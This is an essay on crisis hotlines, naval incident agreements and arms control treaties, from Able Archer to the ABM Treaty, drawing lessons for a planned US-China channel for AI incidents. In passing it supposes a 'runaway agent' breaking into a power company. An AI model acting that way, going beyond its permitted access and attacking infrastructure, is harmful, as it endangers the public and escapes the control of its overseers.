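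The belief that there had been a scare also had consequences, whether or not it was true. A week after the exercise, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one. He wanted a small group of experts to help set up channels to Moscow. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that the exercise may have mattered most because this belief influenced Reagan, who went on to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later remembered him as much more dismissive of Soviet fears, but the diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time.

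The hotline was working but played no part in these events. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* notes that the two governments had opened talks in Moscow in August 1983 on adding a fax machine to it. A line between leaders helps only if one of them knows there is something to ask, and American leaders didn't realise how the exercise might look to the Soviet side. A Soviet commander who expected a surprise attack would have gained little by asking the attacker. Advance notice would have been more useful, and by the spring of 1984 some American security officials thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises.

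### Routine notices and the Norwegian rocket

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the following year. Staff work around the clock, exchanging notices in standard formats that leaders don't need to read. At first these were mainly about test launches of ballistic missiles. Later treaties added notices about inspections, missile movements and weapons data, and the two countries have since also used the link for warnings about cyber incidents.

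The volume of traffic is much higher than the hotline's. Under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. The staff therefore get constant practice, and an officer who sees an unexpected launch can check it against what the other side has announced. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. Apparently, a government may keep sending routine notices even when it is no longer willing to accept inspections.

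Advance notice is of little use, however, if it doesn't reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody told the crews of the Russian early-warning radars. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian officers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from their country, and it fell near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

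Experts disagree about how dangerous the episode was, since Russia and the United States were on good terms and Yeltsin may have exaggerated his own role, but the failure itself is not in doubt. Norway had done what it was supposed to do, and the mistake happened inside the Russian government. A warning about AI could fail in the same way. If an American official tells China's foreign ministry about a runaway agent, the message still has to reach the analysts who are watching the agent break into a power company.

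### The call China refused

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and one between their militaries, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. The military line has reportedly worked at least once. Ruhl describes a 2020 episode in which American defence officials learned that the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), feared an attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that no surprise was coming and that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. If the account is accurate, the PLA really did hold a misperception like the one in the Able Archer story, and a phone call helped to correct it.

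The line failed in February 2023. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, on the crisis line, but Wei declined to talk, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon crisis* (2023). China said the balloon had been collecting weather data and had blown off course, and it had offered a rare expression of "regret", CNN (2023) reported. Its defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, argued that a quick call could have prevented an unnecessary crisis. That might have been true when the balloon first appeared, but Austin called only after it had been shot down.

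American officials may have expected too much of the line. War on the Rocks suggests that they had learned from dealing with Moscow to treat a hotline message as urgent and to expect a quick answer. China had kept them waiting before, for several days after American aircraft accidentally bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and for 12 hours after an aircraft collision in 2001. Pacific Forum explains that Beijing puts its wider political aims ahead of crisis communication, in which case refusing a call can be a form of protest. Some delays may also happen simply because a Chinese minister can't say much until the leadership has decided on its account of events.

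Another explanation is that China sees crisis lines as a licence for risky American conduct. Most encounters between the two militaries happen near China, and CISS compares a code of conduct for these encounters to giving "seat belts to speeders". An American commander who knows that a phone call can contain an accident may order ships and aircraft closer. Pacific Forum reports that the PLA sees American proposals for new channels as an excuse for provocative operations. According to Breaking Defense's *Why a US Navy admiral says China won't pick up the military hotline* (2023), Rear Admiral Michael Studeman of the US Navy also suspected that Beijing ignored calls because of how it thought Americans saw the hotline.

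If Chinese leaders believe that the fear of an accident keeps some American patrols away, they lose some of that deterrent when accidents become less dangerous. China wants fewer patrols and the United States wants safer ones, and better communication can't resolve that disagreement. A 2021 Global Times opinion piece similarly argued that dialogue over a military hotline could no longer solve problems such as routine American reconnaissance off China's coast.

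The seat-belt argument explains China's general reluctance better than it explains the refusal in 2023, when the intruding craft was Chinese. The ministry's complaint about the "atmosphere" suggests that Wei was protesting the shooting down of the balloon, or at least that Beijing didn't want to seem to accept it.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warned in 2026 that a hotline could go unused in the same way after a politically sensitive AI incident. The seat-belt argument could also apply here. If Chinese officials expect most runaway agents to come from American companies, they may see the planned AI incident channel as permission for those companies to be careless. Routine notices between technical staff might survive a quarrel better than calls between ministers, because nobody has to be seen talking to the other side.

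### Whether the hotline was talk without agreement

The hotline is an odd example for the advice in the subtitle of R Street's article, "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", because the two governments signed a memorandum to set it up. Without the memorandum, they would have had no common equipment, no shared encryption and no duty to keep the line working or deliver the messages. The risk reduction centres also rest on a signed agreement.

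R Street's main objection to formal agreements is that one side may secretly cheat while the other holds back. That objection hardly applies to a hotline, which doesn't limit weapons or need inspectors. If either government had let the line stop working, the other would have found out at the next hourly test. The memorandum is therefore an especially easy joint commitment to keep, and its success is only weak evidence that governments could keep a promise to limit AI.

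American leaders didn't treat the hotline as a substitute for limits either. On the day the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control" and hoped that agreement on "more encompassing measures" would follow. Less than seven weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline opened more than three weeks after that, so it can't have produced the treaty. The Cuban crisis had probably made Washington and Moscow more willing to sign both agreements.

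In 1971 negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led to the first limits on long-range missiles a year later, set up a working group that prepared an agreement to add satellite circuits to the hotline. Another group prepared an agreement on nuclear accidents, and the two governments signed both on the same day. The accidents agreement committed them to warn each other of certain accidents and planned missile launches. Ruhl wants a similar agreement for AI, perhaps with notice of major training runs.

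R Street has a stronger case for keeping crisis channels separate from limits. In 1962 the Soviet Union offered better communications only as part of a plan for general disarmament, and the negotiations stalled. The two governments agreed on the hotline once they were willing to negotiate it separately, and they continued to negotiate about weapons.

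## Rules for encounters at sea: the 1972 Soviet and 1998 Chinese agreements

A hotline helps leaders explain an incident after it happens. In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies caused so many incidents that both governments eventually wanted rules to prevent them. Ships bumped each other on purpose, aircraft flew low over decks, and gun crews aimed at vessels they did not intend to sink. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone on board, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their crews' behavior. The 1998 agreement between the United States and China on the same problem committed them only to hold meetings.

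### What the two navies agreed in 1972

Washington proposed talks in March 1968, but Moscow didn't accept until November 1970, according to FAS. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012), a study from the US National Defense University, argues that fear of escalation was probably the main reason for the agreement. More than 200 Soviet vessels took part in the Okean 70 exercise in 1970, which showed how an incident between two ships might draw in others nearby. A Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains were mature or skilled enough for such encounters. By then, Soviet ships and aircraft were also spying off the American coasts, where they were as vulnerable to harassment as American ones were near the Soviet Union.

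The Soviet side wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft. These would have been easy to measure, but they might have kept American crews too far away to watch Soviet ships properly. The US Navy refused. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (a professional association), explains that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question.

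The agreement instead set general rules of conduct. It told commanders to observe "strictly the letter and spirit" of the international collision regulations, according to JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute. A ship spying on another had to stay far enough away to avoid endangering it, and ships had to keep clear of a carrier that was launching or landing aircraft. Neither side could simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, launch objects towards passing ships, shine lights at their bridges or perform aerobatics above them. Ships in sight of one another had to signal their manoeuvres, and the two navies developed a special set of signals during the agreement's first year. Each side also had to announce dangerous activities on the high seas, usually three to five days ahead.

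The ban on simulated attacks made the other side's intentions easier to judge. A captain can't easily tell whether a gun crew aiming at his ship is practising, teasing him or about to fire. If both navies have stopped simulating attacks, a gun turning towards him is a much clearer warning. But he may also be quicker to shoot, so the rule makes encounters safer only if crews nearly always obey it.

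The agreement had no penalties and no inspectors, though it hardly needed inspectors because the crew of a harassed ship saw any violation and could record it. That crew's navy then complained to the other side's naval attaché, an officer posted at the embassy, without going through the foreign ministries. Delegations led by naval officers also met every year to review the incidents. In 1973 the two governments extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. FAS notes that none of this affected the size of either side's forces or the weapons they carried.

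### Fewer incidents, for uncertain reasons

Two years after the agreement took effect, the number of incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

These figures don't prove that the rules worked. Redden and Saunders report that incidents had also fallen markedly from late 1968 through 1969, without any agreement, and then increased in 1970. So a comparison that starts from a bad year may show an improvement even if the rules had no effect. Relations between the two countries were also improving in 1972, and leaders who wanted them to improve further could have ordered their captains to avoid incidents. Pedrozo took the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and didn't explain who had counted the incidents or what qualified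 as one.

The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was a harder test, because the two navies sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo reports that no serious incidents occurred between them and partly credits the agreement. This is stronger evidence than a low count in a quiet year, but it is one case, and both navies had other reasons to be careful.

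The annual reviews provide better evidence, because they link particular complaints to particular changes. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) quotes Lehman as saying in 1983 that when Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, American officers raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviet navy had also complained about how American aircraft joined up with its bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman was defending an arrangement that his own department ran, but as a member of the Reagan administration he had little to gain politically by praising Soviet cooperation.

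The reviews also continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, American officials complained of eight incidents around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship the US Navy had sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but declined most of the usual entertainment, though their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

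Privacy probably helped. The US Navy stamped papers for the reviews as being for American and Soviet eyes only, according to Winkler's 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. At one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised that the man would be punished, which he could hardly have done in front of reporters.

### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

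On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships, the USS *Caron* and the USS *Yorktown*, off the Crimean coast. The American ships were exercising innocent passage, the right to sail through another country's coastal waters without threatening it. The Soviet government claimed that foreign warships needed its permission, and the US government had sent the ships to challenge that claim.

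The Incidents at Sea Agreement covered the high seas, so it didn't clearly apply in waters Moscow regarded as its own. The Soviet captains apparently understood what the American ships were doing and wanted to stop them, so clearer signals between the ships would not have helped much.

The two governments settled this dispute by negotiating over the law. In September 1989 they issued a joint statement that all ships, including warships, have a right of innocent passage without asking permission or giving notice. Pedrozo sees this as a sign of the two powers' shared interests, since both had navies that operated worldwide and gained from free access to other countries' waters.

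The two sides never settled their dispute over minimum distances, and it still causes trouble. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the American destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea. Moss wrote that the two navies were still meeting to discuss violations, most recently in July 2017, although there had been breaks of several years.

### An agreement to hold meetings

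Twelve NATO members eventually signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. But American negotiators didn't want the phrase "incidents at sea" in the title of their agreement with China, because they thought it would make the relationship sound like the Cold War. The two countries' defence ministers signed it as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998.

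*Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, provides for annual meetings of two or three days. An admiral or general leads each delegation, and the two sides must agree on the agenda. Working groups of specialists can study particular subjects, and either side can ask for a special meeting about a specific concern. The details of the discussions stay private. Suggested topics include how ships should communicate when they meet and how to avoid accidents, but the agreement sets no rules for what ships or aircraft must do.

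The duty to meet is also weak. Special meetings need both sides' consent, and a side that can't attend a meeting only has to notify the other in writing. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* dismisses the arrangement as an agreement "to talk about talking".

### The EP-3 collision

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot ejected but was never found. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days. Redden and Saunders blame the Chinese pilot's manoeuvres.

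The two governments disagreed about whether the American plane should have been there. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls fishing and other resources in an exclusive economic zone that usually extends 200 nautical miles from its shore. China claims it can also restrict foreign military activity in its zone, including surveillance. The United States says it needs no permission for such activity, and all but a handful of countries regard these zones as international waters for military purposes.

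The consultation mechanism didn't prevent the collision and was too slow to help in the crisis that followed. Its special meeting took place in Guam in September, five months after the crew's release. But the maritime talks resumed fairly quickly, apparently before most other military contacts. Redden and Saunders report that the collision interrupted military contacts for more than a year, yet officers from both sides met in a working group in Beijing in December 2001 and held their annual meeting in Shanghai the following April. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) describes the atmosphere in Shanghai as "professional and cooperative".

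Pedrozo reports that Chinese pilots also began to intercept American planes more safely and that the two navies had fewer confrontations, though neither government had agreed to any new rules. One fatal collision may have made both sides more careful. This is another reason not to give the 1972 rules all the credit for the calmer years that followed them.

But the harassment continued, because civilian vessels and law enforcement agencies took over much of it. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the underwater listening cable of an American surveillance ship, the USNS *Impeccable*, south of Hainan. They then stopped in front of the American ship, forcing it to make an emergency halt. Only one of the three Chinese government vessels at the scene belonged to the navy.

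### The 2014 rules and the 2022 suspension

In November 2014 the two defence ministries added rules for encounters between ships. Crews were to avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns, radars or torpedo tubes, a rule whose wording came from the 1972 agreement. They were also to use signals that Pacific navies had developed together. Rules for encounters between aircraft followed in September 2015.

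The new rules are looser than the Soviet ones. They aren't binding under international law, and they leave each side's position on the exclusive economic zone unchanged, according to The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014). Crews should follow the air rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences*, 2015). A pilot ordered to drive away a spy plane could therefore argue that keeping a safe distance would defeat his mission. Kraska and Pedrozo object in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016) that such a text hides the lack of any real agreement and makes existing law less clear.

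Binding language alone would probably have made little difference, since the 1972 agreement had no penalties either. It worked because both navies wanted fewer accidents and kept returning to the annual review. The maritime meetings with China have been less reliable. China suspended them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they didn't resume until April 2024.

During those 20 months, the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, and a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American B-52 bomber. The suspension therefore stopped the meetings when the two militaries had the most to discuss. Xi promised Biden in November 2023 that China would reopen its military channels, but the maritime talks didn't restart until five months later.

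The two sides have met twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A working group met in Hawaii in May 2026, and CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the officers discussed the current situation at sea and in the air. The annual meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen. Officers from the US Pacific Fleet, Air Force and Coast Guard attended. The two sides reviewed the past year's practice and chose topics for 2027. Global Times reported no figures for incidents or violations, so the meeting is evidence that the talks have recovered but not that encounters have become safer.

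### Why China had less reason to want safer encounters

American analysts have also argued that China loses something if encounters become safer, much the same point as the CISS comparison with seat belts for speeders. Redden and Saunders liken risky interceptions to what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, in which one side deters another by creating a risk that neither fully controls. Such a threat gives the weaker side more influence than its ships and aircraft otherwise could. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but more about national security.

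In 1972 the Soviet navy was spying on American ships all over the world, so safer encounters protected its own operations too, whereas China in 2012 had few comparable operations near the United States. Redden and Saunders expected China's interests to change over the next 10 to 15 years as its navy grew and travelled further. That period is almost over. The regular meetings since 2024 would fit their forecast, but they would fit equally well with a temporary improvement in relations between the two presidents.

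The two navies also had different incentives at home. Soviet admirals gained prestige by dealing with the US Navy as equals. Redden and Saunders thought China's navy instead gained public support, and a stronger case for funding, by standing up to American ships.

China also tends to treat good political relations as a condition for military talks. Winkler offers a more practical explanation for the interruptions. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their countries' leaders, but the Chinese agreements are only between defence ministries, which the central government can order to break off contact. In 2023 he suggested a new agreement between the two governments. That might make a suspension more embarrassing, but Chinese leaders would still have reason to order one if they see the talks as a reward for good American behaviour.

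Washington has interrupted military contacts too. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the Soviet review by six months after an American officer was killed in East Germany. After the EP-3 collision, the Pentagon reviewed its exchanges with China sceptically and then resumed them cautiously, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Even so, the Soviet reviews mostly continued when other military contacts stopped, while the Chinese meetings stopped with other contacts in 2022.

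### Pedrozo's case against copying the Soviet model

Pedrozo, who had worked at the Pentagon during the negotiations for the 1998 agreement, argued in 2012 that the United States should not sign an incidents at sea agreement with China. His main worry was the dispute over coastal waters. He predicted that China would use the negotiations to demand minimum distances, then use those distances to push American surveillance out of its zone. He also noted that an agreement between navies would not cover the fishing boats, cargo ships and law enforcement vessels responsible for most of the recent harassment.

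He also thought new rules were unnecessary, because international collision regulations had been in force since 1977 and China was already ignoring them. An agreement would boost the prestige of the Chinese navy, which he considered no match for the American one, and suggest that the two countries were in a Cold War.

The prestige argument is weaker now, because China has acquired aircraft carriers and its navy is important whether or not Washington signs anything. The 2014 rules also partly address his main worry, because the United States accepted them without giving up its legal position. But he was right about the civilian vessels. A rule for naval officers doesn't restrain fishing crews, so a government can send them to harass a ship without breaking the rule.

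Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful about the meetings themselves. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they argue that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some value in the talks. They propose modelling an AI dialogue partly on the 1998 agreement. The maritime talks have lasted 28 years despite a fatal collision and a 20-month suspension, which supports the claim that such talks can be sustained. It doesn't show that the talks made encounters safer, and Pedrozo complained that China used them mainly to object to American arms sales to Taiwan and American surveillance off the Chinese coast.

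The Soviet reviews are a better guide to what such meetings can achieve, because the officers could judge each incident by rules they had agreed on. The rules were a joint commitment, and discussing violations helped each navy understand what the other found threatening. The agreement did not require either country to give up ships. But both already wanted to avoid accidental clashes, and the agreement did not cover the disputes in which one of them was willing to risk a collision to get its way.

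## Treaties that limited weapons: navies, germs and missile defences

Unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, some treaties have limited the weapons themselves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also of 1972, restricted defences against nuclear missiles.

The R Street Institute uses the naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention to warn against signing any agreement on AI. It argues that Japan left the naval treaty openly and built the ships it wanted, while its former partners had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of checking compliance and how little a country loses by defecting.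 It doesn't discuss the ABM Treaty, which lasted 30 years until the United States withdrew.

### Battleships that spies could count

When the naval conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan had all been expanding their fleets. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many of those they had. The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set long-term ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Countries had six months to remove the guns and ammunition from surplus ships, and another year to finish scrapping the ships.

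Japan's naval planners doubted that 60 per cent of the American tonnage was enough to win a war. Japan accepted the ratio after the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their Pacific islands. Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that American code-breakers had been reading Japan's cables, which confirmed press reports about what Japan would need in return for accepting the ratio. Espionage eased the problem Fearon described, in which each side has reasons to misstate what it would settle for.

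The treaty had no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that it hardly needed them, because capital ships were huge and took years to build, usually in open shipyards. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear "from one source or another" if anyone built a battleship. Spies could miss a small excess of tonnage, but the Admiralty thought such an excess would not matter.

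For several years the five navies scrapped ships as agreed and their governments cut naval budgets. But the treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers, not their number, so the admirals turned their attention to them. Costlow, a sceptic of arms control, concludes from this that agreements usually move competition into whatever they leave uncontrolled. A conference on cruisers failed in Geneva in 1927, but a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers.

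### What Japan's exit cost the others

The ratio became a grievance in Tokyo. Admiral Kanji Kato had sworn "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted it, and his faction gradually stripped the treaties' supporters of influence in the navy. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi overruled Kato to get the London treaty approved. An assassin shot Hamaguchi six weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound.

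On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Its ambassador said Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The treaty remained in force until 31 December 1936, so the other powers had two years' warning (*Japan and Treaty*, a news report from the time, in Papers Past). R Street instead dates Japan's withdrawal and "unrestricted construction" to 1934, the year of the notice.

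The treaty may not have weakened the United States by then. During the 1920s, Congress didn't pay for all the ships that the treaty allowed. According to Dingman, it once authorised eight large cruisers but funded only two. The ban on new Pacific bases probably constrained the United States more than the limits on ships did. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, complained that the treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless.

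The historian John Kuehn disagrees with Morison about the ban's effect on the navy. In a 2009 U.S. Naval Institute interview, *Agents of Innovation*, Kuehn argues that the ban pushed American planners to design a fleet that could cross the Pacific without bases on land, using floating dry docks among other things. Pearlman (2010), in a review of *Agents of Innovation*, agrees with Kuehn that the treaty made the US Navy stronger by 1941. Kuehn's argument is persuasive about ship design, but it doesn't show that fortified islands would have been useless in 1941, and nobody knows whether Congress would have paid for them.

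Britain did worse. Dingman concludes that the treaty prolonged the Royal Navy's superiority and made its admirals complacent, so that they relied too heavily on battleships and the base at Singapore, and lost South-East Asia in 1942. But Japan gained little from leaving the treaty. It spent too much on giant *Yamato*-class battleships and neglected the anti-submarine forces that might have saved its merchant fleet. R Street's claim that the treaty favoured the country willing to defect is therefore doubtful.

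Sceptics have a better case in what happened after Japan left. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit but let them exceed it if an outsider did. According to Time, they heard early in 1938 that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true. Japan refused to say, and the United States invoked the clause in April. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported that month that Japanese naval circles had explained that a country with a weaker navy couldn't do without secrecy.

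The three powers had thus kept to a limit for more than a year after Japan was free of it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The naval case supports this only in part, since the United States dropped the limit within months of hearing about the new ships. But the Allies didn't learn until well into the war that the ships displaced more than 60,000 tons. Spies could find out that Japan was building battleships much more easily than they could find out how powerful the ships were.

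### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. One official reason was that the weapons were unpredictable, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty banning them everywhere. Its draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

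The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and by 1990 it had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them. In October 1989 the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain and described the work. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times in little over a year. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed.

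His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it publicly in 1992 under American pressure. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

This case supports R Street's warning about secret cheating, although R Street is wrong that the Soviet Union began developing the weapons after it signed. The harm to the United States is less obvious. Nixon had given up biological weapons more than two years before the convention, so the convention isn't why the United States had none. The Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach American territory outside Alaska, and Leitenberg concludes that their targets would have been in Europe and China. Less visibly, the other parties lost a reason to prepare for a biological attack. Zilinskas (2016),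 in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, judges that all the NATO countries would have been poorly defended against one, and the ban may have made them feel safer than they were.

The Soviet Union may also have misread the United States. From 1965 to 1971, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a secret weapons programme was continuing. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, reports that this campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

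Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the campaign didn't affect the decision to violate the convention. Zilinskas thinks that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably told sceptical colleagues that the Americans had simply moved their work to private companies and universities, but this is an inference because the Soviet records are still secret. Both could be right if Smirnov used that belief to win an argument for something he already wanted. A denial from Washington would not have corrected the belief. Inspections might have, but they would also have exposed the Soviet laboratories.

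Soviet secrecy would also have limited talks. Zilinskas considers it highly likely that only a few members of the General Staff knew about the existing programme when its expansion was under discussion. A Soviet diplomat could have sincerely but wrongly assured an American that there were no such weapons.

### From Glassboro to a treaty on missile defence

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought such defences would make both countries less safe. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and one builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence would be almost useless against a full attack. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of the other side's missiles on the ground, it could stop the remaining 100. The other side would therefore build more missiles to be sure it could retaliate,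 and in a crisis it might fire early for fear of losing them.

British ministers raised missile defences with Premier Alexei Kosygin in London in February 1967, according to an American record at the National Security Archive. That June, Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained his case against missile defences to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". McNamara later recalled Kosygin answering that defence was moral and offence was not. A US government study of summits, held by the Reagan Library, describes the discussions under the heading "Talking Past One Another".

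Yet in May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty based on much the same idea as McNamara's. It banned nationwide missile defences and let each country protect two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut the limit to one area per country.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives much of the credit for US-Soviet arms control to a community of American scientists and strategists. No leader had experience of nuclear war, so leaders' expectations about it depended on the theories and models these experts developed. Adler argues that the experts helped to create an understanding of arms control that both countries shared.

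American records contain some evidence for this. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told an American official that the Soviet government had debated missile defence at length. He said diplomats found it hard to argue for an agreement because opponents could raise technical points that a diplomat couldn't dispute. The official took him to mean the Soviet military (National Security Archive). Experts could have helped the diplomats with such arguments. Dobrynin also thought Johnson had made a mistake in asking McNamara to give his presentation at Glassboro (National Security Archive). The Soviet side proposed the agenda for one Soviet-American meeting from this period, which included ways of reducing missile defences and keeping them "thin" (National Security Archive). At least some Soviet participants were therefore interested in limits, although the agenda doesn't show where they got the idea.

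Interests also changed. In September 1967 the United States announced it would build a missile defence of its own. Moscow then faced a race against a richer country with better electronics, and in 1968 it agreed to negotiate. Nixon's version of the system survived in the Senate by one vote in 1969, so he had reason to trade it away while it still had bargaining value. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the treaty served several purposes at once. Some of its supporters wanted fewer weapons, others wanted to make war less likely, and others wanted to hold back the Soviet Union. If so, the two governments didn't have to share a theory to sign it.

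Coe and Vaynman add improved satellites as a third explanation. American and Soviet negotiators had discussed a similar freeze on missiles in 1964 but failed to agree. By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced the ABM Treaty, each side could check the other by satellite.

The timing suggests that interests and satellites mattered more than anything McNamara said at Glassboro. Kosygin rejected the argument there, and his government agreed to talks only after the Americans had decided to build missile defences. But Adler's account still helps explain what the negotiators wanted. It is strange for a state to give up defending most of its cities unless it believes that defences provoke more missiles. The Soviets weren't fully converted to this view, since they kept the defences around Moscow.

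### Satellites and the radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty relied on "national technical means", in practice mostly satellites, to verify compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide anything from it. A Standing Consultative Commission of American and Soviet officials met in private, usually twice a year, to discuss doubts about compliance. In the 1970s, the Americans complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar during missile tests, which could have helped adapt the radar for missile defence. The practice stopped soon afterwards. The commission worked rather like the navies' annual reviews, because officials judged each complaint by agreed rules.

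The commission could not settle a large violation. In 1983 American satellites found an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because one deep inside could guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of miles from the border and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration publicly called the radar a violation and raised the matter in the commission without success.

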